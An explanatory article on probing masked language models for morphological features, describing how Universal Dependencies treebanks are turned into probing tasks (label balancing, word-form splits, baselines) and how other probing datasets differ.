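# Probing masked language models for morphology: how the tests are built from treebanks and what their accuracy shows

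## Morphological features, masked language models and probes

Morphological probing tests whether a language model's internal numbers contain information about the grammar of words. A researcher runs a sentence through the model and takes the vector (a list of several hundred numbers) that the model computes for one word. The researcher then trains a small separate classifier, called the probe, to predict a grammatical property of the word from that vector, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, or whether a verb is past or present. Most of this work concerns masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, especially the multilingual models mBERT (2018) and XLM-RoBERTa (2019). Probes trained on these models' vectors are often very accurate. People disagree about what that accuracy means, and the disagreement depends on details of the grammar, the models and the scoring.

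### Inflection, agreement and syncretism

Inflection is the change in a word's form that expresses a grammatical category such as tense, number or case. English *walk* becomes *walked*; German *Mann* ("man") becomes *Mannes* in the phrase for "of the man". Finnish inflects nouns much more. Universal Dependencies' *Case*, a page of guidelines for annotating Finnish, lists *talossa* ("in the house"), *talosta* ("from the house") and *taloon* ("to the house") as forms of *talo* ("house"). English uses a preposition for these meanings and does not change the noun.

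Grammarians sort such forms by feature and value. A feature is a property that varies between words, such as Tense or Case, and its values are the options a word can take. *Walked* has the value Past for Tense, *Mannes* has Genitive for Case, and *talossa* has Inessive, the case for being inside something. The labels in probing work usually come from Universal Dependencies (UD), an international collection of treebanks, which are bodies of text with the grammar of each word marked. UD has one set of features for all its languages, but languages differ in which features and values they use. Finnish has fifteen cases, two numbers and no gender, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD for Finnish*. German has four cases and three genders.

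Universal Dependencies' *Morphology* treats a noun's gender as usually a property of the dictionary word. *Mann*, for example, is masculine in all its forms, and a learner has to know this rather than work it out from the ending. A German adjective, however, can change its ending to match the gender of its noun. Probing for gender in nouns therefore tests something rather different from probing for it in adjectives, even though the labels look the same.

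The adjective's behavior is a case of agreement, in which one word takes its form from another. English has a little agreement, as in *the boy sings* and *the boys sing*. In German, *der gute Mann* ("the good man") becomes *des guten Mannes* in the genitive, so the article, adjective and noun all change. In the Finnish for "I love this house", *rakastan tätä taloa*, both "this" and "house" are in the partitive, a case that Finnish uses for some objects. Agreement matters for probing because it marks the same information on several words, so *des guten* still shows the case when *Mannes* is masked.

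In syncretism, one form serves for several values, so the word alone does not show which is meant. English *read* can be present or past. German *die Frau* ("the woman") can be the subject or the object of a sentence, nominative or accusative, and only the rest of the sentence shows which. The linguists Matthew Baerman and Dunstan Brown, whose definition appears in Grammaticon's *Case syncretism*, recognize a case in a language if any word in that language has a separate form for it. German has both cases by this definition, since its masculine article is *der* for subjects and *den* for objects.

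Finnish is less clear-cut, because *talon* means "of the house" but is also the form of the object in "I bought the house". Finnish personal pronouns have a separate accusative (*hänet*, "him" or "her"), so by Baerman and Brown's criterion *talon* seems to be one form that represents two cases. The Finnish UD guidelines use the accusative only for personal pronouns and the word for "who", and label *talon* as genitive in both uses. The annotation scheme therefore partly determines whether a word counts as ambiguous and which answer from a probe counts as correct.

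A word type is a distinct word form, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text, so a page that contains *talon* twice has two tokens of one type. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* lists 10,621 tokens with a case label in one German treebank, from 4,579 types. Because of syncretism, tokens of a single type can have different labels.

### How a masked language model processes a sentence

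Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, the model that mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa follow. They designed it to improve results on tasks such as question answering, and nothing in its training refers to morphology.

The model works on subwords, which are pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program builds this vocabulary beforehand. In the basic version, it starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single pieces, and rarer ones are split into several. To split a word, the program takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the beginning, then does the same with what is left. It might split *talossa* into *talo* and *ssa*, as a grammarian would, or into *tal* and *ossa*.

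Tokenizers split inflected words into more pieces than other words. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, counted the pieces in test sentences from 42 languages. mBERT, with 118,000 subwords in its vocabulary, splits the average word into 1.9 pieces, and XLM-RoBERTa, with 250,000, into 1.7. For the words whose grammar they were testing, the averages rise to 3.1 and 2.6, which they attribute to affixes making words longer. A researcher who wants a single vector for such a word often has to choose among three vectors or combine them.

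Each subword starts with a vector that does not depend on the other words in the sentence. In the smaller version of BERT and in mBERT, this vector has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each subword by combining its current vector with those of the other subwords on both sides. In "I read your letter yesterday", the vector for *read* can include information from *yesterday* after the first layer. The same word therefore has a different vector in every sentence and at every layer, and a researcher can take the vector from any layer.

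A masked language model is trained to fill in blanks. The training program picks 15 percent of the subwords at random. It replaces 80 percent of these with a special mask symbol and 10 percent with a random subword, and leaves the rest unchanged. Ordinary text has no mask symbols, so this mixture reduces the mismatch between training and later use. The model uses the last layer's vector at each chosen position to compute a probability for every subword in the vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability *p* of the original subword by lowering −log *p*. BERT is also trained to predict whether one stretch of text follows another.

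The English BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and mBERT on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained XLM-RoBERTa on more than two terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages, with masked language modeling as its only training task.

Masked language models are trained without grammatical labels. Any pressure toward grammar is indirect. For example, to fill the gap in "the boys ___ every morning" well, a model has to give *sing* more probability than *sings*. Probing is meant to find out whether that pressure produces anything like the categories Number and Tense inside the model.

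### What a probe is, and how to read its score

Acs and colleagues define a probing task as one combination of language, part of speech and feature, such as tense in English verbs. One item in that task could be the sentence "I read your letter yesterday", with *read* as the target word and Past as the label. The researcher freezes the model so that its weights no longer change. The model then turns the sentence into vectors, and the probe receives the one for *read*.

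Call that vector *h*. The simplest probe is linear. For each value *c* of the feature it has a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and it computes a score:

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

The probe's answer is the value with the highest score. Training on labeled items changes only the probe's weights and constants. With 768 numbers in the vector and two values to choose from, the probe has 1,538 adjustable numbers, compared with about 86 million in the layers of mBERT. Other researchers use a probe with one hidden layer, which can also detect patterns that a weighted sum cannot. Researchers keep probes small because the less a probe can compute, the more its correct answers can be attributed to the vectors.

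The researcher then tests the probe on items that were not in its training set. Accuracy is the share of these that it labels correctly, and it should be compared with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. The same German treebank has 4,149 nouns with a case label, by Universal Dependencies' count, and 2,916 of them are singular, so a program that always answered "singular" would be right on 70 percent of them without using the vectors. A probe for number that scored 75 percent on those nouns would be only slightly better than the baseline. The same score would be impressive for a probe that had to distinguish eighteen equally common cases, because the baseline there is under 6 percent.

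### From word vectors to BERT

Before BERT, Köhn (2015) used the method in *What's in an Embedding?* on static word vectors, which give each word type a single vector regardless of the sentence. Researchers had mostly evaluated such vectors with English word-similarity tests, and Köhn wanted to know what the vectors contained and whether they behaved the same way in other languages. Köhn trained linear classifiers on six kinds of vector across seven languages to predict part of speech, some syntactic properties and, where the annotation allowed, case, gender, number and tense.

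Köhn chose linear classifiers partly because they assign each value to a single convex region of the vector space. Suppose the classifier assigns two vectors to the past tense. Each score is a linear function, so at any point on the straight line between the two vectors, every score is the same weighted average of its values at the two ends. Past has the highest score at both ends, so it also has the highest score at every point between them. High accuracy therefore means that the words with a given value lie together in one convex region, but it doesn't show whether anything downstream uses this arrangement.

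Static vectors also limit how accurate a classifier can be. *Put* has the same vector in the present and the past, so no classifier can get both right. Köhn therefore reported an approximate ceiling alongside the majority baseline. This ceiling is the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent label in the training data. The better vectors came near it on all the tasks. Tense had the best results of the four morphological features, though Köhn noted that the baseline was already fairly high for some of these tasks.

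Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, applied the same procedure to translation systems to find out which parts capture the structure of words, and whether it matters how words enter the system or what language it translates into. They trained systems on TED talks, froze the encoder (the half that processes the source sentence) and trained a classifier with one hidden layer on its vectors. Building word vectors from characters helped a great deal. In an Arabic-to-English system, it raised accuracy on full morphological labels from about 68 to 82 percent. Vectors from the first layer gave higher accuracy than those from the second, although the second layer improved the translations.

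The oddest result from Belinkov and colleagues was that Arabic vectors were better for predicting Arabic morphology when the system translated into English, which has little morphology of its own, than when it translated into German or Hebrew. Perhaps the system translated better into English. To look into this, they trained a network to reproduce its Arabic input. It did so almost perfectly, but its vectors were worse for predicting morphology. The training task evidently affects what a probe can find in a network, and performing that task well doesn't guarantee vectors that predict morphology well.

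From 2019 researchers probed BERT and then similar multilingual models. Acs and colleagues explain that these models, unlike translation models, need no parallel texts in two languages, which made it much easier to compare many languages. They built 247 probing tasks to find out how far mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa learn the categories grammarians use, and where in the sentence the relevant information lies. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied the method to 25 models, most of them trained to predict the next word. They asked whether the models group *walk* with *walked*, by meaning, or *walked* with *jumped*, by grammar. Linear probes could predict inflection at every layer, with accuracy above 90 percent at most layers in five of six languages and somewhat lower in Turkish.

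Models like BERT removed Köhn's ceiling. They give *read* a different vector in each sentence, so a probe can in principle get both the present and the past right. But each vector combines information about the word and its context, which makes it harder to tell where a right answer comes from.

Researchers interpret a probe's success in different ways. The most natural interpretation is that the model learned the morphology from raw text during training, since such a small probe could hardly have supplied it. Skeptics reply that even a small probe can memorize which words go with which labels, so its accuracy is evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the same probe's accuracy on a control task, where each word type has a random label. Others use probing to measure how much the vector reduces uncertainty about the label, and they consider a larger, more accurate probe a better instrument.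 The most demanding view is that a model has learned a grammatical category only if it uses it, so altering the relevant part of the vector should change the model's own predictions.

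## How a treebank is turned into a probing dataset

All four interpretations start from an accuracy figure, which depends on the words the researcher puts in the test. Acs and colleagues took their words from UD treebanks and built 247 tasks, the most extensive multilingual dataset for morphological probing that they knew of in 2023. One example sentence is enough to follow most of their procedure. Some steps only keep the tasks manageable, but others, especially the rules on label balance and repeated words, change how impressive a given score is.

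### What UD records for each word

UD gives each word a lemma (its dictionary form), a part of speech from a list of seventeen, and a set of morphological features (Mikulová, Štěpánková et al., 2026, *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC*). It also links the word to its syntactic head, the word it depends on. For instance, a verb is the head of its subject and object. The main verb of a sentence normally has no head and is the root of the structure.

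The treebanks come as plain text in a format called CoNLL-U, with one line per word and tabs between the columns. Under UD's conventions for English, "I read your letter yesterday" looks roughly like this, minus three columns that do not matter for probing:

```
1  I          I          PRON   Case=Nom|Number=Sing|Person=1|PronType=Prs  2  nsubj
2  read       read       VERB   Mood=Ind|Tense=Past|VerbForm=Fin            0  root
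3  your       your       PRON   Person=2|Poss=Yes|PronType=Prs              4  nmod:poss
4  letter     letter     NOUN   Number=Sing                                 2  obj
5  yesterday  yesterday  NOUN   Number=Sing                                 2  obl:tmod
6  .          .          PUNCT  _                                           2  punct
```

The columns give each word's position, form, lemma, part of speech, features, the position of its head and its relation to that head. The line for *letter* ends in "2 obj" because *letter* is the object of word 2, *read*. A zero in the head column marks the root. Vertical bars separate the features, and an underscore marks an empty field.

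The second line already contains the label the probe must predict, Tense=Past. The word's form alone does not show the tense, so an annotator has to infer it, mainly from *yesterday*.

Features in UD belong to whole words. Mikulová and colleagues point out that UD does not divide words into morphemes, the smallest parts with a meaning or a grammatical function. The line for *walked* would include Tense=Past but would not show that *-ed* expresses the past. This helps with probing because *read* can have the same label as *walked* without having a past-tense ending. However, the treebank cannot be used to check whether a probe found the tense in the right part of the word.

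Another difficulty is that treebanks label whole words, while the models compute a vector for each subword. To get a single vector for the probe, Acs and colleagues tried the first and the last subword of the target word in every task, and the last worked better in 98 percent of them. This is unsurprising for languages that mostly inflect words at the end.

UD's values do not always mean what their names suggest. The dissertation *Morphology in the Age of Pre-trained Language Models* (Ács, 2025) includes an annotated sentence containing "was being run". *Run* has Tense=Past there because it is a past participle, and it would have the same value in "will be run tomorrow". A probe for English tense therefore has to predict a property of the verb form, which often but not always matches the time of the event.

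The current release of UD, version 2.18, came out on May 15, 2026. It contains 2,337,062 sentences and 38,181,322 words (Zeman 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*). The previous release had 339 treebanks in 186 languages (Universal Dependencies, *Download UD treebanks*). The treebanks vary widely in size. The Czech treebank that Mikulová and colleagues describe has 3.44 million words, about 9 percent of the collection, while Universal Dependencies lists one for Swiss German dialects with only 100 sentences.

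### From annotated words to tasks

Acs and colleagues write each probing task as a triple, such as ⟨English, VERB, Tense⟩. Ács defines the dataset for a task as a set of *n* items:

$$D = \{(s_i, t_i, l_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

Here $s_i$ is a sentence, $t_i$ is the position of its target word, and $l_i$ is the label. The example sentence gives the item ("I read your letter yesterday.", 2, Past). The position is needed because a sentence can contain the same form twice, as in "I read what you read", and the two occurrences may have different labels.

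One sentence can supply items for several tasks. The same sentence could provide *letter*, with the label Sing, for ⟨English, NOUN, Number⟩, and also *yesterday*, which English treebanks treat as a singular noun. *I* and *your* supply no items because the dataset has no tasks for pronouns. Items do not include the lemma, the head or the syntactic relation.

Ács prefers a separate task for each feature because this keeps the probe small and makes results easier to compare between languages. Belinkov and colleagues instead predicted all of a word's features at once with their translation systems. A German noun can have four cases, three genders and two numbers, so a single classifier would have to distinguish up to 24 combinations, while separate classifiers distinguish four, three and two values.

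Acs and colleagues also chose features that would let them compare languages. UD has more than 130 features, but most occur in only a couple of languages, so they kept four that most of their languages use: Case, Gender, Number and Tense. They combined these with adjectives, nouns, proper nouns and verbs, which are all open classes, meaning that languages keep adding words to them. A closed class such as pronouns has so few forms that it would be hard to fill three sets of items without repeating words across sets.

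Four features and four parts of speech make sixteen combinations, of which fourteen occur. None of the languages has tense in nouns or proper nouns, and only Estonian has it in adjectives. Some combinations look odd to English speakers. Finnish, for example, has a task for case in verbs because some of its infinitives and participles take case endings. *Lukemassa*, "(in the middle of) reading", has the same inessive ending as *talossa*, "in the house". The tasks available in the most languages are number in nouns (37), gender in nouns (32) and number in verbs (27).

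### Which languages qualify

Acs and colleagues used UD 2.9, a November 2021 release with 217 treebanks in 122 languages. To compare mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa on the same items, they needed languages that were in both models' training data, and 55 of the 122 were.

Fifteen of the 55 languages were then excluded. The Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese treebanks had too little morphological annotation, the largest Korean ones used a different set of tags, and eleven other languages had too little data. An Albanian treebank and a Hungarian corpus, both from outside UD, brought the remaining 40 languages to 42. The Hungarian corpus is "silver standard", meaning that a program annotated it and people did not fully correct the result. Hungarian noun case has eighteen values, the most of any task in the dataset. At least some of its labels probably come from a program's analysis, so a probe may occasionally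 be correct when its prediction differs from the label.

These conditions skew the dataset toward languages that mark grammar on words and have well-funded treebanks. A language like Vietnamese, which has almost no inflection, would have little to test. The eleven languages with too little data, however, are missing more because of limited annotation than because of their grammar.

Ács notes that the method works for any language with some morphologically annotated data. UD has grown by more than half since 2021, but a new version of the dataset would probably grow less, because the two models still cover the same languages. Ács and colleagues also require at least 500 sentences, which would rule out small treebanks such as the Swiss German one.

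### Drawing the sentences

Many languages have several treebanks, and Ács and colleagues merge them to get enough items. The creators of each treebank decide which features to mark, so merging can introduce inconsistencies, which Ács lists among the sources of error in the data. Most sizeable UD treebanks are already divided into training, development and test sets. The merged data keeps this division, so a sentence from an official test set can only become a test item, and a sentence used in several tasks is in the same set for all of them. The division also allows a fair comparison with taggers trained by others on the official training sets.

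The sentences have between 3 and 40 tokens, counting punctuation. The lower limit excludes headings and fragments of one or two words, which have almost no context, but it still allows sentences like "I read.", whose tense is ambiguous. The upper limit mostly saves computation. Sentences in the finished dataset average 20.5 tokens, or 38.2 subwords after mBERT's tokenization.

Each task has 2,000 training items, 200 development items and 200 test items. These numbers are small for a machine-learning dataset, and Ács gives three reasons for that. Many languages and tasks can supply this much data. Training on small sets is fast enough to allow a very large number of experiments. The most important reason is that probing is meant to find out what the model knows, rather than what a classifier can learn from the probing data. With hundreds of thousands of labeled words, a probe could learn much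 of a language's morphology by itself, and its success would be weaker evidence of what the model knows.

Before the final test, the researcher uses the development items to decide such things as when to stop training the probe and whether to use the first or the last subword. If the researcher also used the test items for these decisions, the final accuracy would be somewhat too high.

A test set of 200 items gives a rather rough measurement. Each item is worth half a percentage point. For a probe whose true accuracy is 90 percent, the standard error is

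$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

so the luck of which items were in the test could easily move the result by four points in either direction. Acs and colleagues average each result over ten runs with different random starting points. This evens out luck in training the probe, but all ten runs use the same 200 test items. A difference of a point or two between two languages on one task is therefore weak evidence of anything, whereas an average over many tasks is much more stable.

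### Rare values and the 3:1 limit

Some values of a feature are far more common than others, which raises the majority baseline. Acs and colleagues therefore allow the most common value in each task at most three times as many items as the least common one.

In an invented example, a language's treebanks contain 9,000 past-tense verbs and 1,500 present-tense verbs. A program that always answered "past" would be right 86 percent of the time. Under the 3:1 limit, the researcher keeps all 1,500 present-tense verbs and a random 4,500 of the past-tense ones. If the training and test sets drawn from these verbs have the same proportions, the training set has 1,500 past and 500 present items, and the test set has 150 past and 50 present. The same program would now be right on 150 of the 200 test items, or 75 percent.

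The 3:1 limit lowers the majority baseline in this example but leaves it well above 50 percent. An even split would lower it to 50 percent but would also rule out some tasks. If the language had only 700 present-tense verbs, an even split would give 1,400 items, fewer than the 2,400 that a task needs. A 3:1 split would give 2,800, which is enough. Under the 3:1 limit, a two-way task needs at least 600 words with the rarer value.

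With more values the baseline falls quickly. Let the rarest of *k* values have *m* items. The most common value can then have at most 3*m*. Its share of the total is largest when it has exactly that many and each of the other *k* − 1 values has only *m*, so the highest possible baseline is

$$\frac{3m}{3m + (k-1)m} = \frac{3}{k+2}$$

| Values in the task | Baseline if all are equally common | Highest baseline at 3:1 |
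|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 60% |
| 12 | 8% | 21% |
| 18 | 6% | 15% |

Accuracy on each task should be read against that task's baseline, because 60 percent of the 247 tasks have two values and another 20.6 percent have three. A probe with 90 percent accuracy on a task with two values may be 40 points above the baseline or only 15. On Hungarian noun case, the same accuracy would be at least 75 points above it. Averaging accuracy over all the tasks treats these results as equally difficult to achieve.

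The 3:1 limit also makes very rare values a problem. Suppose a language has twelve cases, and the rarest occurs 40 times. The limit would allow at most 120 nouns in each of the other eleven cases, or 1,360 nouns in all, so one rare case would leave the dataset too small for the task. Acs and colleagues avoid this by discarding any value that occurs fewer than 200 times across all of a language's treebanks.

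Finnish noun case loses three of its fifteen values in this way. One of them is presumably the accusative, which the Finnish UD guidelines do not use for nouns. A perfect score on the Finnish task would therefore show only that the probe can distinguish the twelve cases common in nouns. The rare cases are arguably the more interesting test, because a model has fewer examples to learn them from.

Balancing also makes the items unrepresentative of ordinary text. In the invented example, six out of seven verbs in the treebanks are past tense, but only three out of four in the test are. This makes the test better for finding out whether the vectors distinguish the two tenses, but measuring how often a tagger built from the probe would be right on a newspaper page requires different data.

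### Keeping target words apart

No target word may appear in more than one of the three sets. Otherwise a probe could memorize during training that *letter* is singular and label it correctly in the test, without learning anything about number that applies to other nouns.

"Word" in this rule means word form. Ács states that the same form may not be a target in more than one set. In Ács's example, "I read your letter yesterday" is in the training set with *read* as its target, so *read* cannot be a target in the development or test set "regardless of its morphosyntactic analysis". This excludes present-tense *read* as well as past-tense *read*. *Read* may still appear in a test sentence as context for another target.

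The rule does not extend to lemmas, so *read* could be a training target and *reads* a test target, or in Finnish, *talossa* and *talosta*. This probably does little harm for case and tense, since different forms of a word usually have different values, and a probe that only recognized *talo* would still have to work out the case. It is more of a problem for noun gender, because German *Mann* and *Mannes*, for example, are both masculine. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe could give the right gender just by recognizing the noun. Noun gender accounts for 32 of the 247 tasks, and on those the rule protects against memorized answers less than it seems to.

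Because the sets cannot share word forms, filling the 2,000-item training set first would use up most of the frequent words and leave few for the development and test sets. Ács therefore draws the items in rounds of ten for training, one for development and one for the test, so that frequent words can end up in any of the three. Each word stays in the set for which it was first drawn.

The resulting tasks have an average of 2,024 different target words, with about 1,644 in the training set, 189 in the development set and 190 in the test set. Most words are therefore a target only once or twice, and nearly every test item has a different target.

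The dataset includes syncretic forms like *read*, which some earlier datasets left out. Including them makes the tasks more realistic, but there are few of them. Ács reports that only 6.5 percent of words in the full treebanks of the 42 languages are ambiguous for the four features. For most items, someone who knows the language can determine the label from the word's form alone.

### The finished dataset

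After these steps 247 tasks remain, with 592,800 items in total. Russian has thirteen tasks, Icelandic twelve and Latvian eleven, while English has two and Afrikaans, Armenian and Persian have one each. The ten Slavic languages have 79 tasks, almost a third of the total. Acs and colleagues attribute this partly to rich morphology: nearly every combination of feature and part of speech exists in Slavic languages, while a language like Finnish has no grammatical gender and therefore no gender tasks. They also point to the size of the Slavic treebanks, which have over two million tokens for Czech and 1.8 million for Russian in the release they used.

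Acs and colleagues group the 42 languages into ten families, but they count branches of Indo-European, such as Slavic and Romance, as separate families. The usual classification has five. Thirty-five of the languages are Indo-European, and the other seven (Arabic, Basque, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hungarian and Turkish) have 35 tasks between them, about 14 percent of the total. Acs and colleagues call the small number of non-European tasks an important limitation, although they consider Indo-European varied enough to provide examples of many phenomena.

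Any average over the dataset counts each task once, so the imbalance gives Russian thirteen times the weight of Persian. A model that is particularly good at Slavic case and gender will therefore have a higher overall score than one that is equally good at Turkish.

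## How the choice of words, labels and splits changes what is tested

Other researchers have built morphological probing datasets from UD, or from dictionaries with similar labels. These datasets differ in which words they include, whether the probe receives a lone word, a word in context or a whole sentence, and whether it predicts one label or dozens. As a result, 90 percent accuracy means something different in each dataset, even for the same model and feature.

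### Words without sentences

*LINSPECTOR* (Şahin, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 15 kinds of task for 24 languages, all using words without a surrounding sentence. Its morphological labels come from UniMorph, a collection of inflection tables. UniMorph's compilers extract these tables from the online dictionary Wiktionary and match each position in a table to a set of features (McCarthy, Silfverberg and colleagues, 2018, *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology*). An entry links a lemma and its features to a form, for example *prove* and past tense to *proved*. UniMorph therefore labels word types, unlike UD, which labels word tokens.

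Spanish *mandaba* can mean "I commanded" or "he or she commanded". UniMorph has an entry for each meaning, whereas a UD annotator chooses the grammatical person that fits the sentence. Şahin and colleagues leave out such ambiguous forms. They also use only frequent words, according to Acs and colleagues.

Excluding ambiguous words like *read* and keeping only frequent words both narrow the test. Without ambiguous words, the form alone determines every label, so the test cannot measure whether a model uses context to settle an ambiguous case. And because all the words are frequent, a model could have learned each one separately, so a high score is little evidence of how it would handle a rare form that it has to analyze.

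Şahin and colleagues built their tests from dictionaries because, they argued, the treebank tests Köhn used carry over the biases of the texts and the annotators, and ambiguous words make the results inconsistent. A dictionary lists a form once, however often newspapers use it. To check how much this matters, they also built comparable tests from treebanks, with context, and the two kinds mostly gave similar results. The treebank tests were more easily influenced by subject matter and by the most common label, while the dictionary tests worked less well for languages with little variety of words or many ambiguous forms. German noun case, for instance, would be hard to test from a dictionary because most German nouns have the same form in several cases.

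Some of the 15 tasks used by Şahin and colleagues test grammar only indirectly. In one, the probe predicts how many features a word has, and in another it distinguishes real words from invented ones. Acs and colleagues leave out such tasks because they want to test the features themselves. Şahin and colleagues wanted to estimate how useful a set of vectors would be in applications such as parsing, and an indirect test is good enough for that. Several of their tests correlated with performance in applications, especially in languages with rich morphology.

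Researchers still use the word-only tests. *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (Kesen, Lotz and colleagues, 2025) applied four of them to models that read text as images. A model trained on four languages in four scripts captured more of the features than one trained only on English, even in scripts it had not seen in training, such as Greek and Armenian.

### UD sentences with UniMorph labels

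In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) took UD sentences in 36 languages and converted the sentences' labels to UniMorph's, using a program by McCarthy and colleagues.

The program starts from 140 simple correspondences, such as Number=Sing to SG, and then applies rules for each language. Spanish needs such rules because UD and UniMorph label its past forms differently. UD gives *mandaba* the tense value Imp (imperfect) and *mandó*, the simple past of the same verb, the value Past. UniMorph labels both as past tense and distinguishes them by aspect, with *mandaba* imperfective and *mandó* perfective. A tense probe that confused the two forms would therefore make errors under UD's labels but not under UniMorph's.

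McCarthy and colleagues tested the conversion on words that occur in both resources with the same lemma. They measured the share of cases in which the converted label matched one of UniMorph's labels for that word. The language-specific rules raised this share from 17 to 98 percent for Spanish and from 59 to 93 percent for Finnish. For Dutch it stayed at 12 percent. The average was 64 percent across the languages with enough words in both resources.

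Many of the mismatches arise because UD and UniMorph record different things, so the 36 percent figure is not an error rate for UD. In Irish nouns, for example, UD marks gender and UniMorph marks case. A match does not prove correctness either, because McCarthy and colleagues wrote the rules by looking at the same tables they later tested against.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also chose their words differently from Acs and colleagues. They use one task per feature across all parts of speech, so a number task includes nouns, verbs, adjectives and function words such as articles and pronouns. They use UD's own division into training and test sentences and mention no rule against the same word form appearing in both. A French article such as *les* ("the", plural) can therefore be a target many times in training and again in the test. This is closer to ordinary text, but a probe can get part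 of its score by memorizing a few very common words.

Their rule for rare values offers some protection against probes that memorize word forms. They drop any value with fewer than 100 word types in the training, development or test set, whereas Acs and colleagues require 200 occurrences and do not count distinct forms. The rule removes definiteness in Portuguese, which is marked only on articles. Articles are frequent but have just a handful of forms, which a probe could have memorized. The rule also removes the Spanish future tense, which has plenty of possible forms but is rare in the treebank.

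*Morph Call* (Mikhailov, Serikov and Artemova, 2021) uses different sentences for training and test, but the same word can be a target in both. This dataset and the one by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore allow a kind of memorization that the 247 tasks exclude.

### Many labels at once

Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, trained a single linear probe per language and layer to predict a word's part of speech and all its features. The probe makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label, such as Tense=Past, with 89 labels for Finnish and 35 for Korean. Because the labels are separate, the probe doesn't need training examples of every combination of values, as it would with the combined labels Belinkov and colleagues used. It can also predict two values of the same feature for one word, which UD writes as, for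 example, Gender=Fem,Masc.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because most labels do not apply to most words and a probe that always answered "no" would usually be right. Shapiro and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of the probe's yes answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the true labels that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For their main results, Shapiro and colleagues pool the answers for all words and labels before computing F1. Suppose their probe labels *read* in "I read your letter yesterday". The word has four true labels: VERB, Mood=Ind, Tense=Past and VerbForm=Fin. If the probe got three of them right but chose Tense=Pres, precision, recall and F1 would all be three quarters. In a task that tests only tense, the same answer would be wrong. A pooled F1 can therefore reach 0.9 even when the probe does poorly on a difficult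 feature. Shapiro and colleagues also compute F1 for each label, which is better for comparison with other datasets.

Shapiro and colleagues trained on 800 sentences in each language, which gave the Spanish probe 24,345 words and the Turkish probe only 8,244. Spanish and Afrikaans had the highest scores and Turkish the lowest. They warn against concluding that mBERT is worse at Turkish, because the languages also have different labels. The 247 tasks all use the same number of target words, so the amount of probe training data could not explain such a gap there.

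Predicting everything together lets a researcher see which errors occur together. Hebrew can spell "to a" and "to the" the same way before a noun, so the article is sometimes invisible. An adjective after the noun can reveal it, because the adjective takes its own article when the noun is definite. When the probe missed an invisible article in such phrases, it usually made another mistake too, such as missing the article on the adjective or giving a word the wrong part of speech. Separate tasks with different target words would not show this pattern.

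### One label for a whole sentence

In *Universal and Independent*, Serikov, Protasov and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that reads UD files and creates a task for every feature that has more than one value in the data. Across 104 languages, it produced 1,927 tasks, almost eight times as many as Acs and colleagues have.

The program takes one label from each sentence for each feature. If several words have the feature, it uses the one closest to the root of the sentence. In "That too was stopped", both *was* and *stopped* have the value Past, so the program takes the label from *stopped*, which is the root. The probe then receives the vector of a special symbol at the start of the sentence, with no indication of which word the label came from.

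A high score on such a task shows that the vector for the whole sentence reflects, roughly, the tense of the main verb, but not that the vector for *stopped* reflects that word's tense. For number, the word closest to the root may be a verb in one sentence and a noun in the next, so the task does not correspond to any one of the 247 tasks.

Serikov and colleagues set no minimum dataset size and do not balance the labels. They have more than a million examples for Latin and 79 for Akuntsu, an indigenous language of Brazil. Their F1 score weights each value by how common it is. Two of the ten highest-scoring features are Agglutination, which UD uses only for Polish past participles, and Mutation, which it uses for Welsh. In both, one value is far more common than the others. A program that always gave the most common value would also score well on them, so their high scores are poor evidence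 that the model represents them well.

Mikhailov and colleagues also use whole sentences in some of their 46 tasks, which cover English, French, German and Russian. A program damages a sentence by changing the inflection of a word, as in "It make a huge difference", or by removing articles or other common short words. The probe uses the average of the sentence's vectors to predict whether the sentence is damaged.

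*Make* is a valid English word, and the mistake lies in its relation to *it*. Detecting the mistake therefore requires information about agreement, which a probe for the number of a single word does not test. However, the error-detection probe does not have to identify the number, and it might succeed if the vectors reflected only that the sequence of words was unusual.

To test how well simpler cues work, Mikhailov and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on counts of character sequences and subwords. This classifier did best on sentences with missing words, because the program removes words from a short list and their absence is easy to detect. On sentences with changed inflections, it often scored close to chance. A high score for detecting missing articles is therefore weak evidence of grammatical information, weaker than a high score for detecting wrong verb endings.

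Design choices can also affect which model appears better. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020), which tested vectors for whole sentences, reports that the ranking of models changed with choices such as the amount of training data and the type of classifier. Even for English, which has the most data, the results were only partly stable.

### What the labels inherit from the treebanks

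All datasets based on UD inherit its annotation, which Mikulová and colleagues say is the work of more than 700 contributors. This can affect results for proper nouns. UD tags each part of a name such as *New York* as a proper noun, and Acs and colleagues point out that their sampling can pick any part as the target. They give this as one reason for the low accuracy on case in German proper nouns (67 percent for mBERT). The other reason they give is that German shows case mainly on the article.

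Proper nouns account for five of the ten hardest tasks in Acs and colleagues' study. On gender, mBERT averages 87 percent for other nouns but 76 percent for proper nouns. Stanza, a ready-made grammatical tagger that they also ran, drops even more, from 90 to 70 percent. The two systems are very different, yet both do worse on proper nouns, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the words and their labels. It's not obvious, for example, what gender one part of a foreign company's name should have.

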